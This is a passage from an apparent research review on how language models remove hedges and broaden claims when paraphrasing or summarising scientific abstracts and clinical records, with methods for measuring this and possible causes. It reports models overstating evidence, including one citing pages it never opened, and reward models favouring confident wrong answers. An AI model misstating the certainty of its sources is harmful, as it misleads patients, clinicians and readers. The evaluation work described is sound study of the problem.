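| GPT-5.4-nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
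| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Larger Claude models inflated certainty less often than the small one, but deflated it about as often. GPT-5.4 shifted certainty about as often as GPT-5.4-nano but in a different overall direction, making findings less certain twice as often as more certain. On X-ray sentences, however, GPT-5.4 made 16.2% of paraphrases more certain and 2.8% less certain. Whether a model tends to inflate or deflate certainty in one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat other kinds.

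Belem and colleagues also tested longer texts, which are closer to what people usually ask models to summarise. The five original models paraphrased 500 abstracts from 2020 and summarised each in one sentence. The judge matched the claims in each output to claims in the abstract, then compared their certainty. Between 15% (GPT-5.4-nano) and 25% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) of the matched claims shifted in certainty. Shifts were less common than for single sentences but more lopsided, with 3 to 11 times as many claims gaining certainty as losing it. In the full findings sections of X-ray reports, only 2% to 5% of the compared sentences shifted. These figures, which Belem and colleagues call initial evidence, cover only claims kept in the output, and no human raters have validated the matching step.

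Models did worse on scientific texts than on radiology texts, for both single sentences and whole documents. The prompts may have contributed to the gap for single sentences, because the prompt for paraphrasing scientific sentences included an instruction to avoid copying phrases and the prompt for X-ray sentences did not. They cannot explain the gap for whole documents, because there the instruction was in the prompt for paraphrasing X-ray reports but not in the prompt for abstracts.

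### Repeated rewriting

Belem and colleagues had each of the five models paraphrase a text, then repeatedly paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions, and compared every version with the original. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase. With X-ray sentences, inflation kept growing, while deflation hardly grew. By the fifth version, inflation was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than after the first, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it had doubled from 20% to 40%.

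The wording often became more certain in small steps. "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became effusions that "may be present" and then effusions that "are present". The X-ray sentences had about three times as many uncertainty markers per 100 words as the scientific findings, so there were more to lose at each pass. Belem and colleagues suggest this may explain the difference, but they did not test it. They also did not compare the models with a chain of human writers.

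A system that drafts a medical summary, simplifies it and then shortens it could make a claim slightly stronger at each step. Comparing each version only with the one before could miss the overall change, because going from "could be" to "may be" looks like no change.

### Doubtful diagnoses

Du and colleagues built their test from 1,200 discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports, choosing documents with a wide spread of uncertainty. A rule-based program marked 9,184 diagnoses and other findings in them, along with the words that showed how sure the writer was of each. About a third of these findings (3,233) are firm negatives such as "no pneumonia", so closer to 6,000 express real doubt.

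Three models from 2025 each wrote a short handoff summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. Du and colleagues first checked whether each marked diagnosis still appeared. The *uncertainty retained rate* is the share of the remaining diagnoses that kept the same level on the five-level scale from "no evidence of" to "workup for". The *certainty assertion rate* is the share of these that lost the marker, so that "possible pneumonia" became "pneumonia".

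| Task | Model | Diagnoses still mentioned | Uncertainty retained | Certainty asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician summary | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 43% | 42% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 46% | 38% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 53% | 44% | 38% |
| Patient rewrite | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 34% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 39% | 43% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 38% | 43% |

Even when a model kept a diagnosis, it preserved the doctor's level of certainty less than half the time. Another 4% to 6% of the diagnoses kept became more certain without becoming definite, and only 1% to 2% became more hedged. The published categories don't account for the remaining 8% to 16%. Telling the models not to turn hedged statements into definite ones helped, but even the best result preserved the doctor's level of certainty only 63% of the time.

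Patient rewrites did worse than clinician summaries on every measure in the table. Multiplying the first two rates gives the share of all marked diagnoses that came through with their certainty unchanged, which was about 23% for clinician summaries and 11% to 18% for patient rewrites. A handoff summary can acceptably omit a diagnosis, which reduces only its coverage. But a patient rewrite is supposed to keep the meaning of the whole text, and patients are less able than doctors to notice that a firm statement was originally a guess.

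The true losses may be smaller. Du and colleagues do not explain how they identified the level of certainty in a model's text. If they searched for the cue words on their list, they would have missed "the scan did not show pneumonia" and "you might have pneumonia", because the list includes neither "did not show" nor "might have". Such everyday phrasing is more common in a patient version, so missing it could also account for part of the gap between the two tasks.

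Other evidence on lay readers is mixed. In the X-ray experiment by Belem and colleagues, four of the five models shifted certainty less often when simplifying a sentence for a patient than when paraphrasing it, though the simplification prompt included an instruction to preserve all clinical information. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found similar scores for three audiences. Claims with no basis in the trial record were the worst problem for all three models, and slightly worse in the versions for patients. Plain language does not seem to require the losses that Du and colleagues found.

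### Where the studies agree and where they differ

The most consistent result is that models overstate more often than they understate. This holds for scope and certainty, for abstracts and hospital notes, and for most of the models. The size of the imbalance varies, partly because the source texts differ. Du and colleagues chose documents full of uncertain diagnoses, which could gain certainty more easily than lose it, while half of the X-ray sentences that Belem and colleagues used were already confident.

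Two of the studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. It broadened conclusions more than any other model that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, but in the other study it inflated and deflated the certainty of scientific findings about equally often. Both can be true because a model can widen a claim and hedge it in the same sentence, as Llama did with the aspirin trial. Because the broadened claims often contained words such as "suggests" or "may", as Peters and Chin-Yee note, a developer who tested only for lost hedges would have missed Llama's main fault.

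In Belem and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted the certainty of 29% of X-ray sentences when it paraphrased them. In Du and colleagues' study, it failed to retain the certainty level of 57% of the diagnoses it kept in clinician summaries. The second task was harder because the model had to condense documents averaging 572 words. The scoring also differed. Belem and colleagues asked a judge which of two sentences sounded surer, and a change from "likely" to "probably" would count as no difference. Du and colleagues assigned each diagnosis to a fixed level, so a move from "likely" to "possible" always counted as a change.

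None of these percentages is a general error rate for language models. The counts of broadened abstracts and the results on whole abstracts are the most relevant to a tool that summarises journal articles. The clinical figures apply to a tool that summarises patient records, where a claim concerns one person and scope matters less than the strength of the diagnosis.

### Models compared with human writers

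Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 clinical articles with summaries of the same articles in NEJM Journal Watch, which medical experts write for other experts. The models' summaries were significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion, while the experts' summaries were not. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

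That figure pools very different models. Four of the six sets of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo or from ChatGPT-4, the chatbot built on it. The paper's coefficients give odds ratios, relative to the experts, of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. With a different mix of models, the pooled figure could have been much higher or lower. The comparison also left out the Claude models, which were the most likely to have matched the experts because their summaries had stayed closest to the abstracts.

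The result supports only the conclusion that, in early 2025, replacing an expert digest for doctors with a plain request to ChatGPT-4o or DeepSeek would have produced many more broad claims. It does not show that models overstate more than people who write about science for the public. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press officers may have stronger reasons to hype a finding, and that a model told to write as an expert might also behave differently. The Cardiff figures for press releases do not allow that comparison, because this study counted a summary as broad if it contained even one result in the present tense.

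Peters and Chin-Yee contrast their result with an earlier study of clinical summaries, in which the best adapted models scored higher than human experts for completeness and correctness. Both findings can be true, because a summary can include every important result, get each one right and still state it too broadly.

Belem and colleagues compared models with journalists, using scientific findings paired with sentences from published news stories. The judge found a shift in certainty in 23.9% of the journalists' sentences and in 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news versions of the same findings. They stress that this was not a controlled comparison. The journalists may have read the whole paper or had other editorial aims, while each model was given one sentence to rewrite as another.

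The choice of pairs probably also favours the journalists. The researchers kept only pairs that human raters had judged close matches, which would have removed many news sentences that strayed far from the paper, but they kept every model rewrite. The journalists' rate also depends on who is judging. In the study by Wührl, Wright and colleagues, people rated 33% of news reports as more certain than the paper. The model judge found a lower rate, 23.9%, even though it counted shifts in both directions. The gap between models and journalists is large enough to take seriously, but its size is unknown until both write from the same material.

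There is no human figure for clinical documents, because Du and colleagues did not ask doctors to write the same summaries. We therefore can't tell from their data whether doctors would keep more of the doubts than Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

### Models from the second half of 2026

The newest models in the three studies are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Belem and colleagues tested in spring 2026. No direct rerun on later models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Several studies from October and November tested such models on related tasks and found both overstatement and too much caution.

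Overstatement remains common in research reports that draw on many sources. Singha Roy and colleagues scored the main claims in such reports from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that a claim was materially stronger or broader than the cited evidence. Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of claims by GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol scored at least 3. The figures were 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 46% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. This is a stricter test than comparing a summary with one abstract, because a second model searched all the cited documents for evidence against each claim. Some of the overstatement may have come from models not reading their sources, since Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

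In this test, the Claude models overstated about twice as often as the GPT models. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarising science based on their March 2025 results. That advice is now a poor guide to choosing a model, at least for reports that combine many sources.

A model can overstate its sources and also hedge its own conclusion too much. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six systems, including GPT-6 Astra, whether 40 research questions had already been studied. None had, because the questions came from newly accepted papers. In 43 cases, an answer described an earlier paper as settling the question or coming close, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. The models rejected 31 of these 34 descriptions when they checked the papers separately. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be open,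 but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers.

Revising scientific prose is the closest task to those in the three main studies. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers and asked for versions that would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 8%, compared with 15% and 0.2% for the much older GPT-4o. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none. The trend among GPT models is towards caution, the reverse of what Peters and Chin-Yee saw between older and newer models in 2025. However, the prompt in this study encouraged caution.

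When asked only to polish a text, none of the 12 models added qualifications that the original did not support. This task is much like the paraphrasing task that Belem and colleagues set, and the result suggests that the newest GPT models do not add hedges by default. It does not show whether they still drop hedges, because Liao and colleagues' main measures count claims that a model weakened or withdrew and would not detect a "may" that became "is".

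## How to measure whether hedges and scope survive

A test of a summariser has to identify which of the source's claims appear in the summary, then compare their certainty and scope with the original. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* divides the task the same way, first identifying texts that discuss the same information and then measuring how the information changed. Most published instruments handle only the comparison, and a mistake in matching the claims can look like a distortion or hide one.

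### Splitting and aligning the claims

An invented source sentence reads, "Among 240 night-shift nurses, a 20-minute nap was associated with fewer medication errors over four weeks, and it may also reduce fatigue." A model summarises it as "Short naps reduce nurses' errors and may reduce fatigue."

The source sentence makes two claims, one about errors and one about fatigue. Whoever splits it has to copy the shared limits into both, because "night-shift nurses" applies to the fatigue claim too. If the limits stay only with the first claim or become separate facts, later steps won't detect that the second claim has lost them. The tester then matches each claim to its counterpart in the summary and records how it changed.

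| Source claim | Counterpart in the summary | Strength and certainty | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nap was associated with fewer medication errors | Short naps reduce nurses' errors | Stronger: an association became a cause | Broader: no night shift, nap length, type of error or four-week period |
| The nap may reduce fatigue | Short naps may reduce fatigue | Same | Broader: no nurses and no nap length |

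The second row would pass a test that looked only for a lost "may", so certainty and scope need separate labels.

A source claim with no counterpart in the summary is an omission, and a summary claim with no counterpart in the source is an unsupported addition. Neither should be counted as a changed claim, and a judge model can confuse the two. In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) had models compress groups of related documents into 100 words and had a judge model score the results for hallucination, with 10 meaning none. Scores fell from nearly 10 to between 3.6 and 7.0, mainly because the judge treated missing details as invented ones.

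Fahimi and colleagues also recommend splitting the source into facts once, before anyone sees a summary, and reusing the list for every system. This takes less work and prevents the summaries from influencing which facts are listed. Their method extracts 20 to 100 facts per document and marks each as a main point or a supporting detail.

Du and colleagues used fixed rules to build their list of doubtful diagnoses, so that a model would not be tested against labels written by the same kind of model. They then searched the model's text for each diagnosis, matching either its wording or its concept in a medical dictionary. Two of the researchers checked 891 of the listed diagnoses and their uncertainty cues, and judged 82% to be correctly extracted, so nearly one in five entries in the list may contain a mistake.

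Journal abstracts have no such dictionary of claims, so Belem and colleagues left the matching to their model judge, which had to answer "N/A" where the rewrite had added something. A missed match inflates the number of omissions, and a false match can make the judge report a distortion that isn't there. A tester should check a sample of the matches by hand before trusting any rate that depends on them.

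### Why similarity scores miss the change

Many developers evaluate summaries with similarity scores such as BERTScore. BERTScore represents each token of two texts as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, then averages the similarities. In a summary of several hundred words, omitting the word "possible" once barely changes the average.

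Du and colleagues computed BERTScore for all their model outputs and got 82% to 86% for every model, task and prompt. When they told Gemini 2.5 Flash to leave hedged statements hedged, the share of diagnoses that kept their level of certainty in its clinician summaries rose from 46% to 63%, but BERTScore rose only from 84.7% to 86.5%. A developer who tracked only BERTScore would have missed both the original problem and how much the instruction helped.

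Belem and colleagues had two models edit 400 scientific findings to sound more or less certain, with as few other changes as possible. The typical edit involved two to four word changes, and a standard measure of similarity in meaning rated the typical pair as almost identical. Such a measure is reasonable for comparing topics, but it can't be used to check whether hedges survive.

A general grade from a model judge has a similar weakness. When Fahimi and colleagues had a judge score five models' summaries of research papers, the average hallucination scores all fell between 9.99 and 10.00 out of 10. Such a grade cannot separate a careful summariser from a careless one, so evaluators have to ask the judge about certainty directly.

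### Word lists, causal scales and classifiers

The simplest way to measure certainty is to count hedge words from a list. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, compared these counts with trained readers' ratings of how certain a finding sounded, and found a correlation of only 0.55, where 1 would be perfect. They give the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which expresses strong doubt but contains no word from the list.

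The same word can also express different degrees of doubt. Du and colleagues' full list puts "possible" and "could be" under two levels of uncertainty. It also puts "suspicious for" under "possible", although the paper's main text gives it as a sign of "probable". A summary could therefore move up or down a level without changing what a doctor would understand.

Word lists work better for trends across thousands of texts. *SciZoom* (2026) tracked ten hedge words in abstracts on machine learning and language processing, and found that their frequency fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use. A list that misclassifies individual sentences can still detect such a fall, as long as its error rate is the same in both periods.

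For causal claims, a graded scale gives more information than a count. *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) reduced the seven Cardiff levels to four. Most of the wordings in the table come from *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies* (Wang and Yu, 2025), which used a closely related scale.

| Level | What the sentence states | Typical wording |
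|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | "had no effect on" |
| 1 | Correlation | "associated with", "linked with", "predictor" |
| 2 | Conditional cause | "may", "might" or "probably" with a causal verb |
| 3 | Cause | "increase", "lead to", "contribute to", or "can" with a causal verb |

The tester assigns a level to each side and subtracts. In the nap example, "was associated with" is level 1 and "reduce" is level 3, so the claim rose by two levels. Wang and Yu merged levels 1 and 2 because general readers have trouble telling them apart. The merged scale still detects a change from "may reduce" to "reduces", but not one from "associated with" to "may reduce".

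Both versions of the scale combine causal strength and certainty in one rating, though one can rise while the other falls. Changing "is associated with" to "may cause" adds both a causal claim and a hedge, but the scale records only a rise. The scale also doesn't cover claims that aren't about a relationship, such as how common a disease is.

Researchers have trained classifiers to assign these labels. They usually evaluate them by F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged cases that are right, and has a maximum of 1. Wang and Yu's classifier scored 0.89 at distinguishing causal, correlational and other sentences. Detecting exaggeration is harder because it requires comparing two texts, and both must be labeled correctly. A classifier that labels 90% of sentences correctly, with independent errors, gets both right only 81% of the time.

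Wright and Augenstein tested methods for comparing claim strength on 663 pairs of abstracts and press releases. Based on expert ratings, 144 pairs were exaggerated and 113 were understated. They used 100 pairs for training and the rest for testing. Their best method for learning from a small number of labelled pairs scored 0.47. Wührl and colleagues later trained classifiers for several kinds of distortion. The best scored just under 0.6 for causal strength and certainty, and 0.47 for deciding which of two texts was more general.

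Belem and colleagues ran the certainty classifiers from Pei and Jurgens and from Wührl and colleagues on findings they had edited. The classifiers detected when a sentence had become less certain but mostly missed increases in certainty. In one case, an edit changed "suggested" to "strongly support", but the score rose only from 0.997 to 0.999 because the classifier had already rated "suggested" as almost fully certain.

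This fault matters because models overstate claims more often than they understate them. It may also help explain an odd result from Pei and Jurgens, whose classifiers rated news reports as less certain than the abstracts they described. A measure that detects losses of certainty better than gains would tend to produce that result even if journalists raised and lowered certainty equally often.

### A model judge that compares pairs

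Belem and colleagues concluded that certainty is easier to compare than to score, since a model that sees one text at a time has nothing to compare it with. When they asked GPT-5.4-nano to score each sentence separately from 0 to 1, the typical difference between an original and its deliberately altered version was about zero. Thelwall also warns that a model rating the strength of claims may base its rating on an article's topic as well as its wording. Comparing two versions of the same text keeps the topic constant.

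Du and colleagues found a similar benefit from comparison when they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the level of uncertainty in short clinical snippets. The model was weakest on "probable" and "possible". When it saw several snippets at once, its F1 score rose from 0.72 to 0.83 on "probable" and from 0.67 to 0.76 on "possible".

Belem and colleagues built a judge from GPT-5.4-mini that compares the original with the rewrite, labelled only Text A and Text B. It explains its reasoning before picking one of five answers, from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It then repeats the comparison with the texts swapped, because models are often biased toward one position. If both answers favour the same text but differ in strength, the weaker one counts. If they conflict, the pair counts as unchanged.

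The judge gave inconsistent answers across the two orders on 7% to 18% of the scientific pairs, depending on the task and the model that wrote the text. When a stronger model, GPT-5.1, reviewed these pairs, it called half of them ties and was itself inconsistent on another third. In most of these pairs, the two texts therefore seem to differ little, and a judge that saw each pair in only one order would have reported many of them as distortions.

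The researchers used the edited findings as a test with known answers. They ran it on an earlier version of the task, with three options (A, B or a tie) and 100 pairs of each kind.

| Judge | Less certain: detected | More certain: detected | Same certainty: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 52 | 69 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 88 | 80 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning first | 99 | 91 | 13 |

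A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real changes it detects, and its *specificity* is the share of unchanged pairs it marks as unchanged. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before answering, its sensitivity rose and its specificity fell from 96% to 87%. Nine of its 13 false alarms were reports of inflation, so the judge may add slightly to the imbalance that researchers use it to measure. Its sensitivity is probably lower on ordinary rewrites, since models wrote the test pairs specifically to change certainty.

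A test on artificial edits also can't show whether the judge rates certainty as people do, so Belem and colleagues recruited 138 US adults with university degrees and kept the answers of the 129 who passed quality checks. Each person compared 20 pairs from a pool of 240, using the same five options and without knowing that a model had written one of the texts. The researchers correlated each person's answers with the average of everyone else's. On Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, the average individual scored 0.34 and the judge scored 0.47. The best earlier classifier scored 0.16 lower than the judge.

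The judge is therefore a better stand-in for the average reader than one randomly chosen person. It still disagrees with that average on many pairs, and the validation covers only single sentences about scientific findings. A developer who wants to use it on patient records or whole abstracts needs to validate it again on those texts.

A GPT judge might also favour GPT models. Belem and colleagues rescored the rewrites with a classifier based on the work of Wührl and colleagues, and the GPT models ranked in the same order. But the classifier detected shifts in 29% to 42% of the five main models' news rewrites, compared with 44% to 75% for the judge, so rates from different instruments are not directly comparable.

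A checklist is an alternative to a single comparison. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) gives the judge six questions about certainty, such as whether the summary turns a hypothesis into an established fact. A developer can see from the answers what went wrong, but not from a verdict like "slightly B". However, four of the six questions cover only overstatement, so a summariser that hedged everything would do well on them. Such a list should also include matching questions about understatement.

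### What low agreement means for a target score

The 129 people often disagreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Most of the disagreement is probably about small differences. When three of the researchers labelled a sample of the edited findings, they agreed well on pairs with a deliberate change in certainty (a kappa of about 0.74) and poorly on pairs without one (0.22).

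A target of 100% preservation therefore makes little sense, because some raters will see a difference in almost any rewording. The judge in the last row of the table flagged 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equal, so a perfect summariser would appear to distort about 13% of claims. A better target is the rate at which the same judge flags careful human paraphrases of some of the source claims, since that is the best a model can be expected to achieve. A separate, much lower limit on "clear" shifts covers the errors most likely to mislead someone.

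Low agreement also means that more people have to label each pair. If alpha is taken as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters as *k*α/(1 + (*k* − 1)α). With α = 0.25, three raters reach only 0.50. The study by Belem and colleagues had about 11 ratings per pair, which gives 0.79. A developer who checks a judge against only one colleague's ratings therefore learns little about the judge.

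Training raters is another way to raise agreement. Pei and Jurgens gave theirs an hour of instruction, kept those whose ratings matched a reference set, and held further rounds of practice and discussion, after which alpha reached 0.67. But trained raters apply guidelines that ordinary readers have never seen, so a larger panel of untrained readers is the better standard for a tool that writes for patients.

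### A worked score

Suppose a source contains 20 claims, 14 hedged and six stated firmly. Summariser A keeps 12 of them, seven with the same certainty as in the source, four with more and one with less. Summariser B drops all 14 hedged claims and copies the six firm ones word for word.

| | Summariser A | Summariser B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 12 | 6 |
| Same certainty | 7 | 6 |
| Inflated | 4 | 0 |
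| Deflated | 1 | 0 |
| Coverage | 12/20 = 60% | 6/20 = 30% |
| Preserved, of claims kept | 7/12 = 58% | 6/6 = 100% |
| Preserved, of all claims | 7/20 = 35% | 6/20 = 30% |

B scores perfectly on the share of kept claims whose hedges and scope are preserved, but its readers would think the paper contained only firm results. A developer who tuned a system on that score alone would reward it for leaving out uncertain claims.

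B scores only slightly below A here on the share of all claims preserved. If the source had contained eight firm claims instead of six, B would have scored 40% and beaten A on both figures. The safest addition is to report hedged claims separately. If nine of A's 12 claims were hedged in the source and five of those kept their original level of certainty, A preserved five of the 14 hedged claims and B preserved none.

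Dividing by all claims also penalises short summaries, since a summary with room for only eight of 20 claims cannot score above 40%. Marking the main claims in advance, as Fahimi and colleagues do, gives a fairer denominator. Their score multiplies the share of main facts kept by the share of supporting facts left out. That is risky here because a summary loses points for including a limitation or a dose if the splitter has classed it as a supporting detail.

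### Correcting for the judge's errors

A rate that comes from a model judge includes the judge's mistakes. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for model judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

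Suppose a judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 42% of the kept claims in a large test, the same rate as summariser A's five out of 12. The corrected distortion rate is (0.42 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.32/0.70, or about 46%. If 46 of 100 claims were distorted, the judge would correctly flag about 37 of them and wrongly flag about five of the 54 sound ones, for a total of 42.

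The correction is small here because missed distortions and false alarms nearly cancel out. It matters far more for a summariser that rarely distorts claims. If the same judge flagged 12% of another system's claims, the corrected rate would be about 3%. The first system's corrected rate would then be about 16 times the second's, while its raw rate is only about 3.5 times as high.

The sensitivity and specificity are also estimates, based on pairs that people have labelled. If the tester measured them on 100 distorted and 100 sound pairs and the judge then scored 500 claims, a rough 95% interval around the 46% runs from 37% to 55%. There is a limit to how much scoring more claims can narrow this interval, because much of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled pairs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides code for computing such intervals.

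Claims from the same paper also tend to resemble one another, which makes the true interval wider. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for this in a study of whether pairs of peer-review comments make similar points. Its judge had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get an interval, the researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time varying the judge's two accuracy figures and recalculating the corrected rate. The same procedure would suit a test of summaries.

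The formula becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). It also can't correct for a judge that flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated transaction agents, a judge passed an entire batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the corrected rate was still zero.

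The judge's accuracy must also be measured on the same kind of unit as the rate. A sensitivity measured on single sentences doesn't apply to claims that the judge had to find in an abstract. Reusing the accuracy figures for several summarisers assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them, which is doubtful if one system deletes hedges and another rewords them. To correct inflation and deflation separately, the tester needs a sensitivity and a specificity for each.

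### A protocol for scope

The certainty judge only compares how confident two texts sound, so it would miss any scope limits dropped from "Short naps may reduce fatigue". Scope needs its own test, but no instrument for it has had a validation comparable to that of Belem and colleagues. The closest is from Wührl and colleagues, who asked raters which of two texts was more general, but agreement was low. Questions about one limit at a time should be easier to answer, though this has not been tested. A workable procedure has six steps.

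1. For each source claim, write down the population, the treatment or exposure and its dose, the comparison, the outcome, the time span, the setting, and any quantifier or past tense. Leave a field empty if the source gives no such limit.
2. For each claim that the summary keeps, mark every filled field as the same, broader, narrower or missing. Count a limit as present if a neighbouring sentence states it and a reader would apply it to this claim.
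3. Before looking at any summaries, have a specialist mark the limits whose loss would change who could use the finding or how. Report those losses separately, so that a missing comparison group doesn't count the same as "20-minute" becoming "short".
4. Label scope and certainty in separate sessions. Wührl and colleagues tried having people label every kind of distortion at once, and agreement was very low.
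5. Choose raters who resemble the intended readers. Peters and colleagues found that laypeople read generics more broadly than scientists did, and models more broadly still. A specialist may therefore see no harm in "naps reduce errors", and a model judge that already reads a generic in the source as universal may not notice when the summary makes it so.
6. Test the judge on texts with known answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) has a model write finance texts with at least three or four claims limited to a region, a period or a group of clients, along with easy control texts. The same recipe works for trial reports. Then take faithful summaries and delete one limit at a time. The share of deletions that the judge notices is its sensitivity for that limit, and its verdicts on the untouched summaries give its specificity, so the correction for certainty rates can be used for scope as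 well.

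## Why models drop hedges and widen claims

Researchers have proposed four main causes: writing conventions in the training text, preference training that favours confident answers, pressure to be brief, and what the model has already learned about the subject. Each cause calls for a different fix, so a developer who targets the wrong one may retrain a model without solving the problem.

| Candidate cause | What it predicts | What a developer would change | Evidence so far |
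|---|---|---|---|
| Conventions in the training text | More loss in genres that usually omit hedges, such as news | Pretraining text or fine-tuning examples | Comparisons between tasks and kinds of text |
| Preference training | Lower scores for hedged answers, and more loss after this stage | Instructions to raters, preference pairs or the reward model | Experiments on reward models, but with answers to questions |
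| Compression | More loss in shorter outputs, and little when length stays the same | Length limits and rewards for brevity | Statistical adjustment and a comparison at matched length |
| The model's beliefs | Firmer wording for claims the model accepts, weaker wording for claims it rejects | Preference pairs | A correlation for certainty; experiments on summaries that override their source |

Random word choice is unlikely to be a fifth cause, because Belem and colleagues found that certainty still shifted when the models always chose the most probable word. Nearly all the evidence concerns certainty. The explanations for changes in scope are mainly those that Peters and Chin-Yee offer for their own results but did not test.

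### Conventions in the training text

Much of the writing about science in pretraining data has already lost the hedges of the original research. The Cardiff studies documented this in press releases and news, and Hyland found far fewer hedges in textbooks than in research articles. Peters and Chin-Yee note that scientists often generalise beyond their evidence in their own papers, so models may learn to overgeneralise from journal articles too. A model that has learned these patterns could overstate a new finding however carefully its authors worded it.

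Naming a genre in the prompt affects how often models change the certainty of a finding. When Belem and colleagues asked for a *New York Times* sentence instead of a paraphrase, the share of scientific findings whose certainty shifted rose by 27 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, by 15 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and by only 5 to 7 for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-nano. Phrasing may explain the difference. Claude and Gemini used the language of science journalism, with openings such as "Researchers have" and verbs such as "discovered", while GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept "We find" and the original verb. These figures may understate the effect of genre, because only the paraphrasing prompt told models to avoid copying phrases.

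The lower rates for X-ray reports also fit this account, since radiologists have standard ways of expressing degrees of doubt. But Belem and colleagues also suggest that a model may have seen a published finding, or something close to it, during pretraining and fall back on the familiar wording, which it doesn't have for an individual patient's X-ray. If familiarity explains the distortion, models should distort papers published after their training ended less than earlier ones, whereas if convention explains it, the rates should be about the same. The existing data can't separate the two explanations, because the single-sentence findings had all appeared in the news and the abstracts dated from 2020.

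Imitation of journalists probably doesn't fully explain why models drop hedges and widen claims. The models' news versions shifted certainty two to three times as often as the journalists' sentences did, although that comparison probably favoured the journalists. Models also made many shifts when asked simply to paraphrase, with no genre named. None of these comparisons varied the models' training data, so the evidence that learned conventions cause the shifts remains correlational.

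### What raters and reward models favour

Preference training could remove hedges even from a model that had learned to use them. If raters tend to choose the more confident of two answers, the model will learn to prefer confident wording. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this as one reason most newer models in their tests overgeneralised more than older ones. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then only a "research preview", did better than most of the other new models, as one would expect if it were less fully developed. This is weak evidence, because it rests on one model and the "research preview" label describes how OpenAI released the model, which doesn't show how much preference training it had received.

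*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an early study, gives more direct evidence. It compared how models at different stages of training answered questions. According to Belem and colleagues' summary, models began to prefer phrases that strengthen certainty after preference training, and both reward models and the human preference data penalised expressions of uncertainty.

Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the one at the top of a standard leaderboard. They took correct and incorrect answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put a hedge in front of some: "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". If *r* is the score, C a correct answer, I an incorrect one and U the added uncertainty, a reward model that knows the subject should produce this order:

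*r*(C) ≥ *r*(C + U) ≥ *r*(I + U) ≥ *r*(I)

A reward model should score a plain correct answer highest. It should score a plain wrong answer lowest, because a hedged wrong answer at least warns the reader. All five reward models tended to score the plain wrong answer above the hedged one. Adding the hedge to the correct answer also made the models less accurate at choosing it over a wrong one, by 22.6% on average.

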